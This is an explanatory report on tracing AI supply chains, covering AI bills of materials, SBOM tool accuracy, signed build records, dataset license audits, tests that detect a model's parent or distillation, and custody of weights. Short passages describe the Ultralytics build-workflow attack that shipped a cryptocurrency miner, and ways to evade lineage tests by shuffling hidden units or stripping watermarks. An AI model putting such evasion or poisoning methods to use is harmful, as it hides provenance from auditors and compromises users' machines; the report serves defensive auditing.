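NVIDIA can compare a neocloud's list of GPUs with its own sales records. Companies that buy AI software seldom have an independent record to check the software against. They get a list of components from the seller or make one by scanning the software. Researchers have checked such lists for thousands of programs and nearly 100,000 models. Different tools often listed different components for the same program, and most model inventories did not name the training data.

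### What an AI bill of materials holds

The two dominant formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs) are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Both originally covered ordinary software and later added fields for AI.

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, groups its fields into profiles. The AI profile covers a model's version, license, architecture, training, test results and known limitations. The Dataset profile covers where the data came from, how it was collected and cleaned, and whether it contains sensitive information. The Build profile records a software build's settings, start time and end time, and a hash of its configuration file.

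*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group chose the AI and dataset fields. The group considered 103 candidates and kept 36, preferring information that real projects would probably already have. Only five fields in the AI profile and six in the Dataset profile are required. This makes the format easier to adopt, but a valid file can leave most of the interesting fields blank.

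CycloneDX records a model and each of its datasets as separate, linked components. A "pedigree" section lists the model's parents. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* illustrates this with a fictional text-to-speech model. The example names the parent model and gives a web address for the training data, but has no hash for either. The dataset's version is just "SNAPSHOT," so someone who followed the link later could not tell whether the data had changed.

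The Dutch company that fine-tuned an open model on repair manuals could do better. With invented details, the main fields of its CycloneDX entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Can a customer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | garage-assistant 1.0 | Yes, against the product |
| Hash of the weights | SHA-256, beginning 9f3c | Yes, by computing it again |
| Parent model | open-base-8b, version 2 | Partly, by comparing the weights |
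| License | Same as the parent's | Yes, by reading the parent's license |
| Training data | repair-manuals-2027, 100 million tokens | No |
| Test result | Named the right part in 91% of 500 questions | Only with the same questions |
| Limitations | Not tested on trucks | No |

The entry would look the same if the company had also trained the model on posts scraped from a car forum and not disclosed them.

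### What cybersecurity agencies ask for

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for securing US civilian government networks, held in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a general outline of SBOMs for AI in June 2025, in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a detailed list in May 2026.

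The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists 50 recommended pieces of information in seven groups. For a model, they include a hash of the weights, the license, the training methods and the model it descends from. For a dataset, they include a hash, the license, the sources, the cleaning and labeling steps, and the method used to generate any synthetic data. The list also has a place for a link to an inventory of the hardware the system runs on, which could connect a model's records to a chip's.

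None of this is mandatory, and some answers can be "unknown." For example, a company that builds its product on a hosted model never receives the weights, so it cannot compute their hash and, under the guidelines, should say so.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 partner agencies co-wrote, replaced an American list from 2021. It adds ten fields, including each component's hash and license, the SBOM author's digital signature, and the stage of development at which the author made the SBOM. It covers AI software but adds no AI-specific fields, and refers readers to the G7 list instead.

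The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a software bill of materials (SBOM) to list at least the components a manufacturer chose directly. For ordinary dependencies, CISA also wants the components of those components, at every level. But an SBOM may leave out files that are not code, and a company could argue that model weights are not code.

The author must also state whether any missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. This would help an auditor, because a blank could otherwise mean either.

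Under CISA's demanding test for a good software bill of materials (SBOM), a reader should be able to conclude that the software is safe from a newly discovered flaw if the affected component isn't listed. That conclusion can be wrong if the tool that made the list missed a component.

### Several tools, one program

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three widely used tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with each project's lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package that an installation uses. On average, the tools found these shares of the packages:

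| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

Most of the JavaScript gap comes from disagreement over whether to list packages that developers use only to write and test a program, and that customers never receive. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needs and none of the 4,930 that only its developers need. Prado and colleagues count such packages as missing because attackers have used development packages to get into software. Syft may therefore have found much more than 43.78% of the software that customers receive.

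Syft also treated development packages inconsistently, leaving them out for projects that used one JavaScript package manager and including them for projects that used two others. A buyer comparing two suppliers' lists could easily mistake this inconsistency for a difference between their products.

Other gaps were plain errors. Trivy sometimes excluded a development package but kept the packages it depended on, as if the program used them directly. cdxgen skipped any folder called "examples." It also inferred components from file names, and once listed a nonexistent component called "for@license."

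The tools did much worse without a lockfile. Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that the program has no dependencies. For Rust, cdxgen found only 3.2% of the packages.

Two tools may find the same package but identify it differently. One project used a package from a modified copy on GitHub. Trivy recorded the package's version number, cdxgen recorded the 40-character ID of the commit, and Syft recorded a web address. Software that looks up known flaws by name and version would probably match only Trivy's entry.

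None of the three tools ever filled in the supplier's name, which the 2021 American minimum required. Only cdxgen recorded hashes, and it did so for about 98% of components. A company could therefore unknowingly fail to meet a customer's or regulator's requirements because of the tool it chose.

*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) covered more languages, with 1,000 popular GitHub projects in each of ten, including Python, the main language of AI development. It compared GitHub's built-in SBOM tool with Syft, Trivy and Microsoft's tool on these projects. None of the SBOMs from GitHub's tool fully met the 2021 minimum, again because they omitted the supplier.

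GitHub's and Microsoft's tools gave broadly similar results, but their agreement on components ranged from 43.0% for PHP to 76.8% for Go. When versions also had to match, agreement for Go fell to 32.6%. Versions matter because a flaw usually affects only some releases of a package.

Many companies deliver AI software as a container image, a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run. *Software Dark Matter*, a 2026 paper on files that SBOM tools overlook, cites a study of more than 3,500 images from Docker Hub, a public image library. The paper reports that 51% of the images contained packages someone had installed by hand, and that prominent tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations. Hand-installed packages leave no lockfile entry for a tool to read.

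These disagreements also affect security reports. In another study that *Software Dark Matter* cites, nine tools found between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes a comparison of two tools that check SBOMs for known flaws. Trivy reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and Grype reported 43,553. These counts also depend on how each tool finds flaws, so they are weaker evidence about the inventories than Prado and colleagues' comparison with lockfiles.

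### Inventories of models on Hugging Face

The largest study of AI inventories covers models rather than programs. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each of these, they ran OWASP's generator, which builds a CycloneDX file from whatever the publisher has posted and scores its completeness out of 100.

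The average score was 54.31, which makes the files sound about half complete. Breaking the score down gives a worse picture:

| Category | Maximum points | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields of the file format | 20 | 20.0 |
| General metadata | 20 | 8.0 |
| Name, version, license and similar | 20 | 16.4 |
| Model card: data, limitations, risks | 30 | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 6.8 |

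These add up to 57.0, and penalties for missing fields account for the rest of the difference. Every file gets the first 20 points because the generator writes those fields itself. The lowest score in the sample was 46.60, so a model with almost no documentation can still get nearly half the points.

The counts for individual fields are more useful than the score:

| Information | Share of models |
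|---|---|
| License | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

Nearly every file had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 files had more than placeholder text. An automatic check for a filled-in field would have passed almost all the others.

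Some fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty for all 97,940 models. The generator probably caused much of this, because many publishers describe intended use on their model pages. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may have affected which fields appear. They used only one generator, so nobody can yet say how much the results of two AI inventory tools would differ for the same model.

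Models with one kind of documentation tend to have others. About 6.5% of the models had a license, a dataset and a paper, while 19% had none of the three. The models left out of the study had at most 100 downloads each and are probably documented even less well.

Tools can also collect the information while developers are still working. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that reads the systems developers use to manage training and has a language model write the descriptive parts. In a trial on eight projects, it was accurate for structured fields but did less well on free text. A language model could easily fill the empty descriptions on Hugging Face, which would raise the completeness scores whether or not the descriptions were right.

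### Signed build records

An inventory tool usually examines finished software, while a signed build record comes from the build process itself. Two common open systems are in-toto, which connects the records of successive steps, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which sets levels of protection for the build.

With in-toto, the project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps and whose key may sign each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record containing hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. For the Dutch company, the records might be:

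| Step | Who signs | Files going in | Files coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the manuals | Data team's server | Raw manuals, cleaning program | Cleaned dataset |
| Fine-tune the model | Training platform | Cleaned dataset, parent weights, training program | New weights |
| Build the product | Build service | Source code, packages, new weights | Installer |

A customer can check that the expected keys signed all three records and that the installer has the right hash. It can also check that the dataset coming out of the cleaning step has the same hash as the one going into training. If someone had swapped the dataset in between, the hashes would differ.

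The customer can do all this without seeing the manuals, but it learns only that the company used one particular dataset, not what the dataset contains. Every signature would still be valid if the raw collection contained stolen documents.

SLSA's build levels rank build records by how hard they are to forge. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it, so an employee can't just write one by hand. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of reach of the commands that developers supply.

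These records matter more for training than for ordinary software, because a customer can't repeat a training run and get the same weights. Erfan and colleagues list several research systems that apply the idea to AI. AIBoMGen signs an AI bill of materials during training, with hashes of the data and the model. Atlas and Laminator use protected hardware to vouch for what happened. With protected hardware, a customer relies less on the developer's honesty and more on the chipmaker's security. (Signing a finished weight file is simpler, and establishes who released it but not how they made it.)

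### The poisoned Ultralytics releases

In December 2024, attackers spread malicious code through Ultralytics, a popular Python package for running the YOLO image-recognition models. They exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflows to insert files into its build process. The project's own build service then published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with a cryptocurrency miner that ran on users' computers but did not appear in the public source code.

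A few days later, attackers used an old access token to upload two more poisoned versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main site for Python packages. Signed build records helped investigators work out what had happened, because versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had genuine records that named the project's own workflow, while 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had none.

A customer that insisted on a valid build record would therefore have rejected the two later versions and installed the two earlier ones.

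An SBOM would not have stopped any of the four malicious releases, because it would have listed "ultralytics 8.3.41," the correct name and version of a package that nobody yet knew was malicious. SBOMs would have been most useful after the warning came out. A company with complete SBOMs could have searched them for the four version numbers and found the affected machines in minutes, instead of having to ask every team what it had installed.

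This only works if the lists contain exact versions. An entry such as "ultralytics 8.3 or later" would not show whether a machine had installed a poisoned release. The search might also have missed teams that had installed the package by hand in a container.

### What happens to records when data change

Datasets go through more changes than packages do before anyone uses them. A developer may download a collection, remove duplicates, mix it with others and have a language model rewrite parts of it. A lineage record lists each operation with its inputs, its outputs, the program used and the date. OpenLineage is an open format for such records.

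Other standards describe a dataset at one moment. Croissant, from the AI industry group MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's files, structure and license. The Data Provenance Standards from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, cover where data came from, how it was created and what uses are allowed.

Content credentials are signed statements that a camera or editing program attaches to individual images, videos and recordings. Each statement lists who made the file and how it has changed, and a hash ties the statement to the file. Content credentials were designed to help viewers recognize altered or AI-generated media, but a developer could also use them to find out where a training image came from.

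| What the developer does | Hash of the dataset | Source label on each item | Content credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged | Still matches | Kept | Kept |
| Filters out some items | No longer matches | Kept on the remaining items | Kept on the remaining items |
| Mixes it with another dataset | No longer matches | Kept if both datasets had labels | Kept |
| Resizes the images | No longer matches | Kept if the program copies it | Usually lost or invalid |
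| Has a model rewrite the text | No longer matches | Points to the old text at best | Not applicable |

A changed hash is harmless if the lineage record connects the old dataset to the new one. If the developer skipped one entry, an auditor would have two hashes and no way to tell that one dataset came from the other.

Training data is hardest to trace when a model has rewritten it. A source label can show which web page the model was given, but the new text also depends on what the model learned in training. An auditor who compares the new text with the original may find no shared sentences. This is why the G7 list includes how developers produced synthetic data. A truthful account would name the model that wrote the text, and the auditor would then also need that model's training records.

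### Audits of licenses and training summaries

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, ran the first large audit of dataset licenses. They traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their original papers and web pages. On the popular sites where developers find datasets, more than 70% had no stated license, and error rates were above 50%. The researchers' own searches reduced the share without a license to about 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed, but nobody had copied it to those sites.

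The correct licenses were often more restrictive than the ones listed on the hosting sites. A company that checked only the hosting site could in good faith have used research-only data in a commercial product.

The group's later audits looked at the sources behind the license labels. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains whose text is in common training collections. Between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions by site owners fully barred AI crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. An accurate record of what a site allowed in 2019 may therefore not show what its owner allows now.

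Another audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had a restrictive license, but more than 80% of the content in widely used ones came from sources that restrict commercial use. In many of these cases, the dataset's own record would have looked complete and consistent, and an auditor would have found the conflict only by checking the data's sources.

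*Don't Trust the Label* also found many unknown licenses when it traced the chain from datasets to applications. These audits counted different things, so their percentages don't show a trend. But the problem clearly persisted after the 2023 audit, since more than a quarter of the models in Erfan and colleagues' sample had no license in 2026.

The EU's public summaries of training content are newer, and many developers do not have to publish one for their older models until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes a framework for judging the summaries and applies it to those already published. Such a review can check whether a developer answered each part of the template and whether the answers are clear enough to use, but not whether the developer left out a dataset, because the reviewers have no access to the training data.

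### Checking a record against the thing it describes

Most of these audits test whether a record exists, has its fields filled in, or agrees with another record. Testing whether the record is true requires access to the software or data. CISA's minimum elements for an SBOM similarly include the author's signature but leave confirming the SBOM's accuracy and completeness out of scope.

For software, outsiders can sometimes do the harder test of checking the inventory against the product, because the components are still in it. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes JBomAudit, a program that compares an SBOM with the compiled Java code that a customer receives. CISA likewise suggests using tools that analyze finished programs to find unlisted components.

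Training data are not in the product the way software components are, so an auditor would have to visit the developer, take a random sample of the stored training set, and trace each item to a listed source. As with missing chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one item from an unlisted source if such items made up 1% of the dataset. Checking that many is manageable, even for a dataset with billions of items. But the auditor can sample only the dataset the developer provides. If the developer also trained on a second collection and later deleted it, the sample would not reveal it. A signed record from the training platform would help, because its hash of the data used in training would not match the hash of the dataset the auditor was given.

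## Tests and surveys that trace model weights

A signed record from the training platform can connect a model to its data and its parent model, but only if the developer kept and shares the record. Most published models come with no such record, so researchers have looked for evidence in the models themselves, by comparing either the numbers in two weight files or the answers two models give. Both approaches work well when nobody has tried to disguise the model.

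### Signing the files

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the project, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explain. A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. OpenSSF's format covers them all with one signature:

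1. The tool computes a hash of every file.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list.
3. The developer signs the whole list and publishes the signature as a separate file.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

Because the signature covers the whole list, an attacker can't pair genuine weights with a tampered tokenizer.

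A developer can sign a model with its own private key or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an account with a login provider. With the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user has to name the expected signer's identity, because anyone can sign a model and a valid signature from a stranger proves very little. HiddenLayer reports that two large model collections, NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the format.

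Fine-tuning a signed model for even an hour slightly changes many of its weights and gives the new file a completely different hash. Quantizing the model has the same effect. The altered copy fails the signature check just as an unrelated model would, so the check can't show which model a file was derived from. The person who fine-tuned the model could sign a statement naming the original, but someone who wanted to hide the original would not.

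### How many models name a parent

Hugging Face lets publishers tag a model with its "base model," the model it was derived from. The tag is optional and nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it on 29.6% of 1.92 million models. *TensorDex* (2026) counted 2.75 million models in March 2026 and found lineage tags on 25.8%. Popular models are tagged more often, but 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth still had no tag. Some untagged models have no parent to name because their developers trained them from scratch, so the share without tags overstates how much lineage information is missing.

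*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) checked 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no model card or one with no useful information about the model's origins. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining cards listed the model's immediate parent. The others often listed only the original ancestor. By this estimate, about one model in five had a usable record of its parent.

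*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the most detailed map of declared relationships between models, covering 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized copies, none of which had children. Most family trees are similarly broad and shallow, but some reach nearly 40 generations. Missing declarations add up quickly in a long chain. If each developer had an even chance of naming the parent model, all the links in a five-link chain would be recorded only about 3% of the time.

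In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child model had a different license from its parent. The changes tended to be from restrictive licenses, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. The Gemma license forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include a copy of the license. A company that reads only the MIT license on a model derived from Gemma could break those terms without knowing they exist.

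*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which weighted models by downloads, seems to conflict with this. It found that licenses allowing open use were losing share to licenses with acceptable-use policies. Both findings can be true, because developers of popular models may be attaching more conditions while the people who modify those models drop the conditions.

A child's model card is also about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues could count only declared links, so these figures leave out any link that a developer hid.

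### Comparing weights

Developers start training a model by setting its weights to random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of "hidden units," small groups of weights that can be reordered without changing the model's answers. Two models that start from different random numbers are therefore unlikely to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but leaves them in the same positions.

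*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test. The test pairs each unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, most units match the unit in the same position, whereas in unrelated models unit 1 is no more likely to match unit 1 than unit 4,000. The test gives the probability that unrelated models would match so well by chance.

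The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which made 210 pairs. It found all 69 related pairs, with probabilities too small for the computer to represent. The developers of one model, Llemma, had started with Llama 2's weights and trained them on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2's own training used. The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same procedure but different random starts. The test correctly treated these as unrelated, so it detects inherited weights and not similar training.

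Someone trying to evade this test can shuffle the model's hidden units without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which compares two sets of signals inside each layer that an evader would have to shuffle in the same way. This test still recognized a Llama 2 descendant after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Unlike the first test, however, it does not give exact probabilities.

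Anyone can now run a simpler comparison on a laptop. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that reads 100–300 MB of a 15 GB model and compares this sample with 37 well-known base models in about two minutes. The tool made no errors on 13 related pairs and 107 unrelated ones, but this test was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, checking every model on Hugging Face against just one candidate parent would produce tens of thousands of false accusations.

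The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, because merging roughly averages the parents' weights. The published recipe for Monarch-7B combined its three parents in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the user has to supply the list of possible parents, and leaving out a real one gives misleading proportions. The tool also failed to connect SOLAR-10.7B to its parent, because SOLAR's developers had expanded the model from 32 layers to 48.

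A similarity score means little without a comparison to unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir say people argued over the number for days before anyone showed that unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. That range makes 0.927 look much more suspicious, but Bin Adil and Aamir would still call it only "statistically consistent with derivation."

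Two models can be siblings, made by the same company with a similar training process, without either having started from the other's weights. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B are an example. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier weight tests often confused siblings with unrelated models. The paper's own measure, which tracks how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer, separated the groups much better. The older tests may be enough for a license dispute, which is usually about whether someone reused the weights.

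### Comparing outputs

Many companies offer a model only through a website or an API (a connection for other programs), so outsiders can't see the weights. They can still ask the model questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives a suspect model and its possible parent the same short, random pieces of text and counts how often both continue with the same token. The test then repeats this with unrelated "control" models, because any two language models will agree some of the time.

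The researchers tested more than 600 Hugging Face models in two groups. Precision is the share of the test's accusations that were right, and recall is the share of derived models it caught:

| Prompts | Precision, models of 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, smaller models | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

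Using more prompts catches more derived models but also wrongly flags more models as derived, because the test starts to pick up slight similarities that have other causes, such as shared training data. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls for the smaller models, precision fell below 10%. That group included medical and coding models, and two coding models will naturally agree more than a coding model and a general one.

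### A worked example

Suppose a suspect model agrees with its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 540. The agreement rates are 62% and 54%, and the average is 58%. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.58 × 0.42 × 2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The gap of 0.08 is about 3.6 standard errors. If the suspect were no closer to the supposed parent than to the unrelated model, a gap this large in the parent's favor would occur about once in 7,000 tests.

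The results aren't independent, because both comparisons use the same prompts and the same answers from the suspect. The suspect will agree with both models on easy prompts. If it agreed with both on 450 prompts, for example, the gap would be about 5 standard errors in a test that allowed for the overlap. Treating the samples as independent is therefore usually the cautious choice.

An investigator who doesn't know the parent may try many candidates, and each extra one is another chance for a coincidence. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of a false match per test:

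| Unrelated candidates tested | Chance of at least one false match at the usual standard | Gap needed to keep the total risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6 standard errors |
| 10 | 40% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 3.9 |

A gap of 3.6 is convincing if the investigator tried 100 candidates, but not if they tried 1,000 and reported only the best match. The thresholds in the table come from dividing the 5% equally among the candidates. Nikolić and colleagues use a slightly less strict method, Holm–Bonferroni, which relaxes the threshold after each passed test.

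A stricter threshold reduces only the risk of a false match by chance. If the supposed parent and the suspect were both trained on the same collection of medical papers, and none of the controls were, the gap could be large and real even though neither model descends from the other.

### Testing models as customers meet them

Companies usually put instructions and chat formatting around a model, which changes its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested several methods under these conditions on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. With each method's threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, Nikolić and colleagues' method found only 19.4% of the related pairs. It did much better when the researchers removed the chat formatting from every model.

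Their own method, Stemma, found 87.8%. It works a little like catching students who copied by looking for identical wrong answers. The researchers choose 40 multiple-choice questions on which the parent confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. They then reorder the options several times and check whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. In one demonstration, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, compared with 10 for an unrelated model.

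Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false matches than true ones in a wide search. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from its own. At Stemma's rates, it would correctly identify about 88 of those and wrongly accuse about 99 others. Zhang and colleagues say nobody should use a score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. A score is more useful for choosing which models to investigate.

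### Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying which model it was built on. Users found references to Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest.

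Moonshot did not object. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership." But Cursor's customers lacked this information. Cursor later published a paper on Composer 2's training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the next version, names Kimi's open weights as the starting point.

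The discovery came from a stray name, not from a lineage test. Testing might have been difficult, because customers can use Composer but can't inspect its weights, and Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the base model's training. By comparison, Llemma's extra training used a little over a third as much computing as Llama 2's training.

European rules might have required Cursor to name Kimi in a public training summary, because Cursor's own training far exceeded the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines. VentureBeat points out that many companies building specialized products face the same choice as Cursor, because many of the best permissively licensed models come from Chinese labs.

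### Distillation moves no file

A company can distill another company's model without having its weights. It sends the model questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Records of who held the original weights won't show this. Weight comparisons miss it too, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a distilled model as independent of the original.

The teacher's owner can search its request logs for suspicious customers, such as groups of accounts with related internet addresses. Outsiders don't have those logs. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. If the newer version is much better at predicting one particular teacher's text, that teacher probably supplied its training data.

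The experiments used 24 student models trained from known teachers and tested the method on the 19 that had improved on their starting models. It picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. Without the starting model, a simple score based on how well the student predicted each teacher's text got two of the three teachers wrong every time. The investigator also needs the probabilities the suspect model assigns to each token, which a commercial service may not reveal. The experiments assumed a single teacher, so a developer that mixed text from several models would be harder to catch.

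A developer can prepare for distillation by putting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in its model's text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained a student on 40,000 passages from a watermarked teacher and then detected the pattern in about 80% of the student's texts. The rate was about 1.4% for a student of the same teacher without the watermark. Rawat and colleagues warn that further training can often weaken or remove such marks.

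Some marks also appear only in certain subjects. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a fingerprint tied to school math problems. When such problems made up 5% of the distillation material, the student model showed the fingerprint on 57 of 100 test questions, above the threshold of 22. It showed the fingerprint on none when the material contained no math problems. A company that distilled only a model's legal knowledge might therefore leave no trace in the math test.

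### Custody of closed weights

When a developer keeps weights private, the best evidence is usually its own access log, which records who opened or copied the files, when, and from which machine. The log is much more useful if the people it covers can't edit it, because otherwise an administrator could copy the weights and then delete the entry.

Encryption can reduce how many people have to be trusted. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server. A machine that needs to run the model first sends the server an attestation, the same kind of signed statement that chips can use in location checks. If the attestation shows approved hardware and software, the server releases the key into protected memory and records the release. The developer then has a list of every machine that could have read the weights. The method still depends on the security of the hardware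 and on the developer not keeping an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

Network records can help trace copied weights because weight files are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than two hours, during which a server that normally sends out only short answers would have unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Those records would not show weights carried out on a physical drive.

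Customers have a different custody problem, since they can't tell which model is answering them. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes tying signing keys to particular running copies of a model and signing each answer, so that a customer could detect a provider that had quietly switched to a weaker model. The draft is one person's proposal, and no standards body has adopted it.

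Withdrawing the key does nothing once a readable copy has left the developer's control. The leaked Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, is an example. Zhu and colleagues compared its weights with those of Llama 2 70B and confirmed that the two models were related. The comparison could identify what had leaked, but not who leaked it or how many people had it. A developer that gave each customer a slightly different copy could at least narrow down the source.

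Retiring a closed model has the same weakness. The developer can delete the files it knows about and destroy the keys to any encrypted backups, which makes them unreadable. It can document both steps but can't prove that nobody kept another copy. An export control on weights would have the same problem, because a license can govern the first transfer but can't bring back a copy.

### Direction, disguise and permission

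Most comparisons can't show which of two models came from the other. If models A and B match, A may descend from B, B may descend from A, or both may descend from a third model that nobody has examined. Release dates often suggest an answer, but a company may have trained its model long before publishing it. A dated signature on an early version would be better evidence, which is one reason for developers to sign models even though the signature no longer matches after fine-tuning.

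These tests are also largely untried on deliberately disguised models. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assumed that the suspect model's developer had not altered it to defeat the test. Bin Adil and Aamir cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had thought robust. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent when its developer had a reason to hide the parent model.

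A positive result doesn't show whether the developer had permission. Composer 2 did descend from Kimi, but Moonshot had approved the arrangement. The parties to a dispute would need the license, the contract and the training logs to establish whether anyone had broken an agreement.

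## Estimates of the compliance burden on companies

Licenses, contracts and training logs can settle a dispute over a model like Composer 2, but keeping them costs money. Published estimates of the burden range from half an hour per form to billions of dollars per law. Much of the difference arises because some estimates cover only the time spent on paperwork, while others cover a company's whole compliance program. Companies also cite the sales they lose to export controls, but they would lose those sales even if tracing cost nothing.

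### What BIS counts

American agencies have to estimate how long their forms take to complete. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China to bring in 100 more license applications a year, at 29.7 minutes each, and estimated the added burden for the whole industry at 28.3 hours. Those figures are inconsistent, since 100 applications at 29.7 minutes each would take 49.5 hours. Even the higher total would cost less than $5,000 at $100 an hour, well below the price of a single H200.

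BIS uses the same standard times in rule after rule:

| Task | BIS's estimate |
|---|---|
| License application | 29.7 minutes |
| Report required under a license | 10 minutes |
| Electronic filing for a shipment | 3 minutes |
| Keeping records for five years | Less than 1 minute |
| Request to be removed from the Entity List | 15 hours |

The half-hour estimate for a license application is an average for a general form that exporters of machine tools also use. An H200 exporter also has to hire a testing laboratory, document its American sales and supplies, and get its Chinese customer to describe its security and remote users. Half an hour might be enough only to fill in the form after that work is done. BIS didn't analyze the effect on small firms, because the law doesn't require it to for a rule issued without prior public comment.

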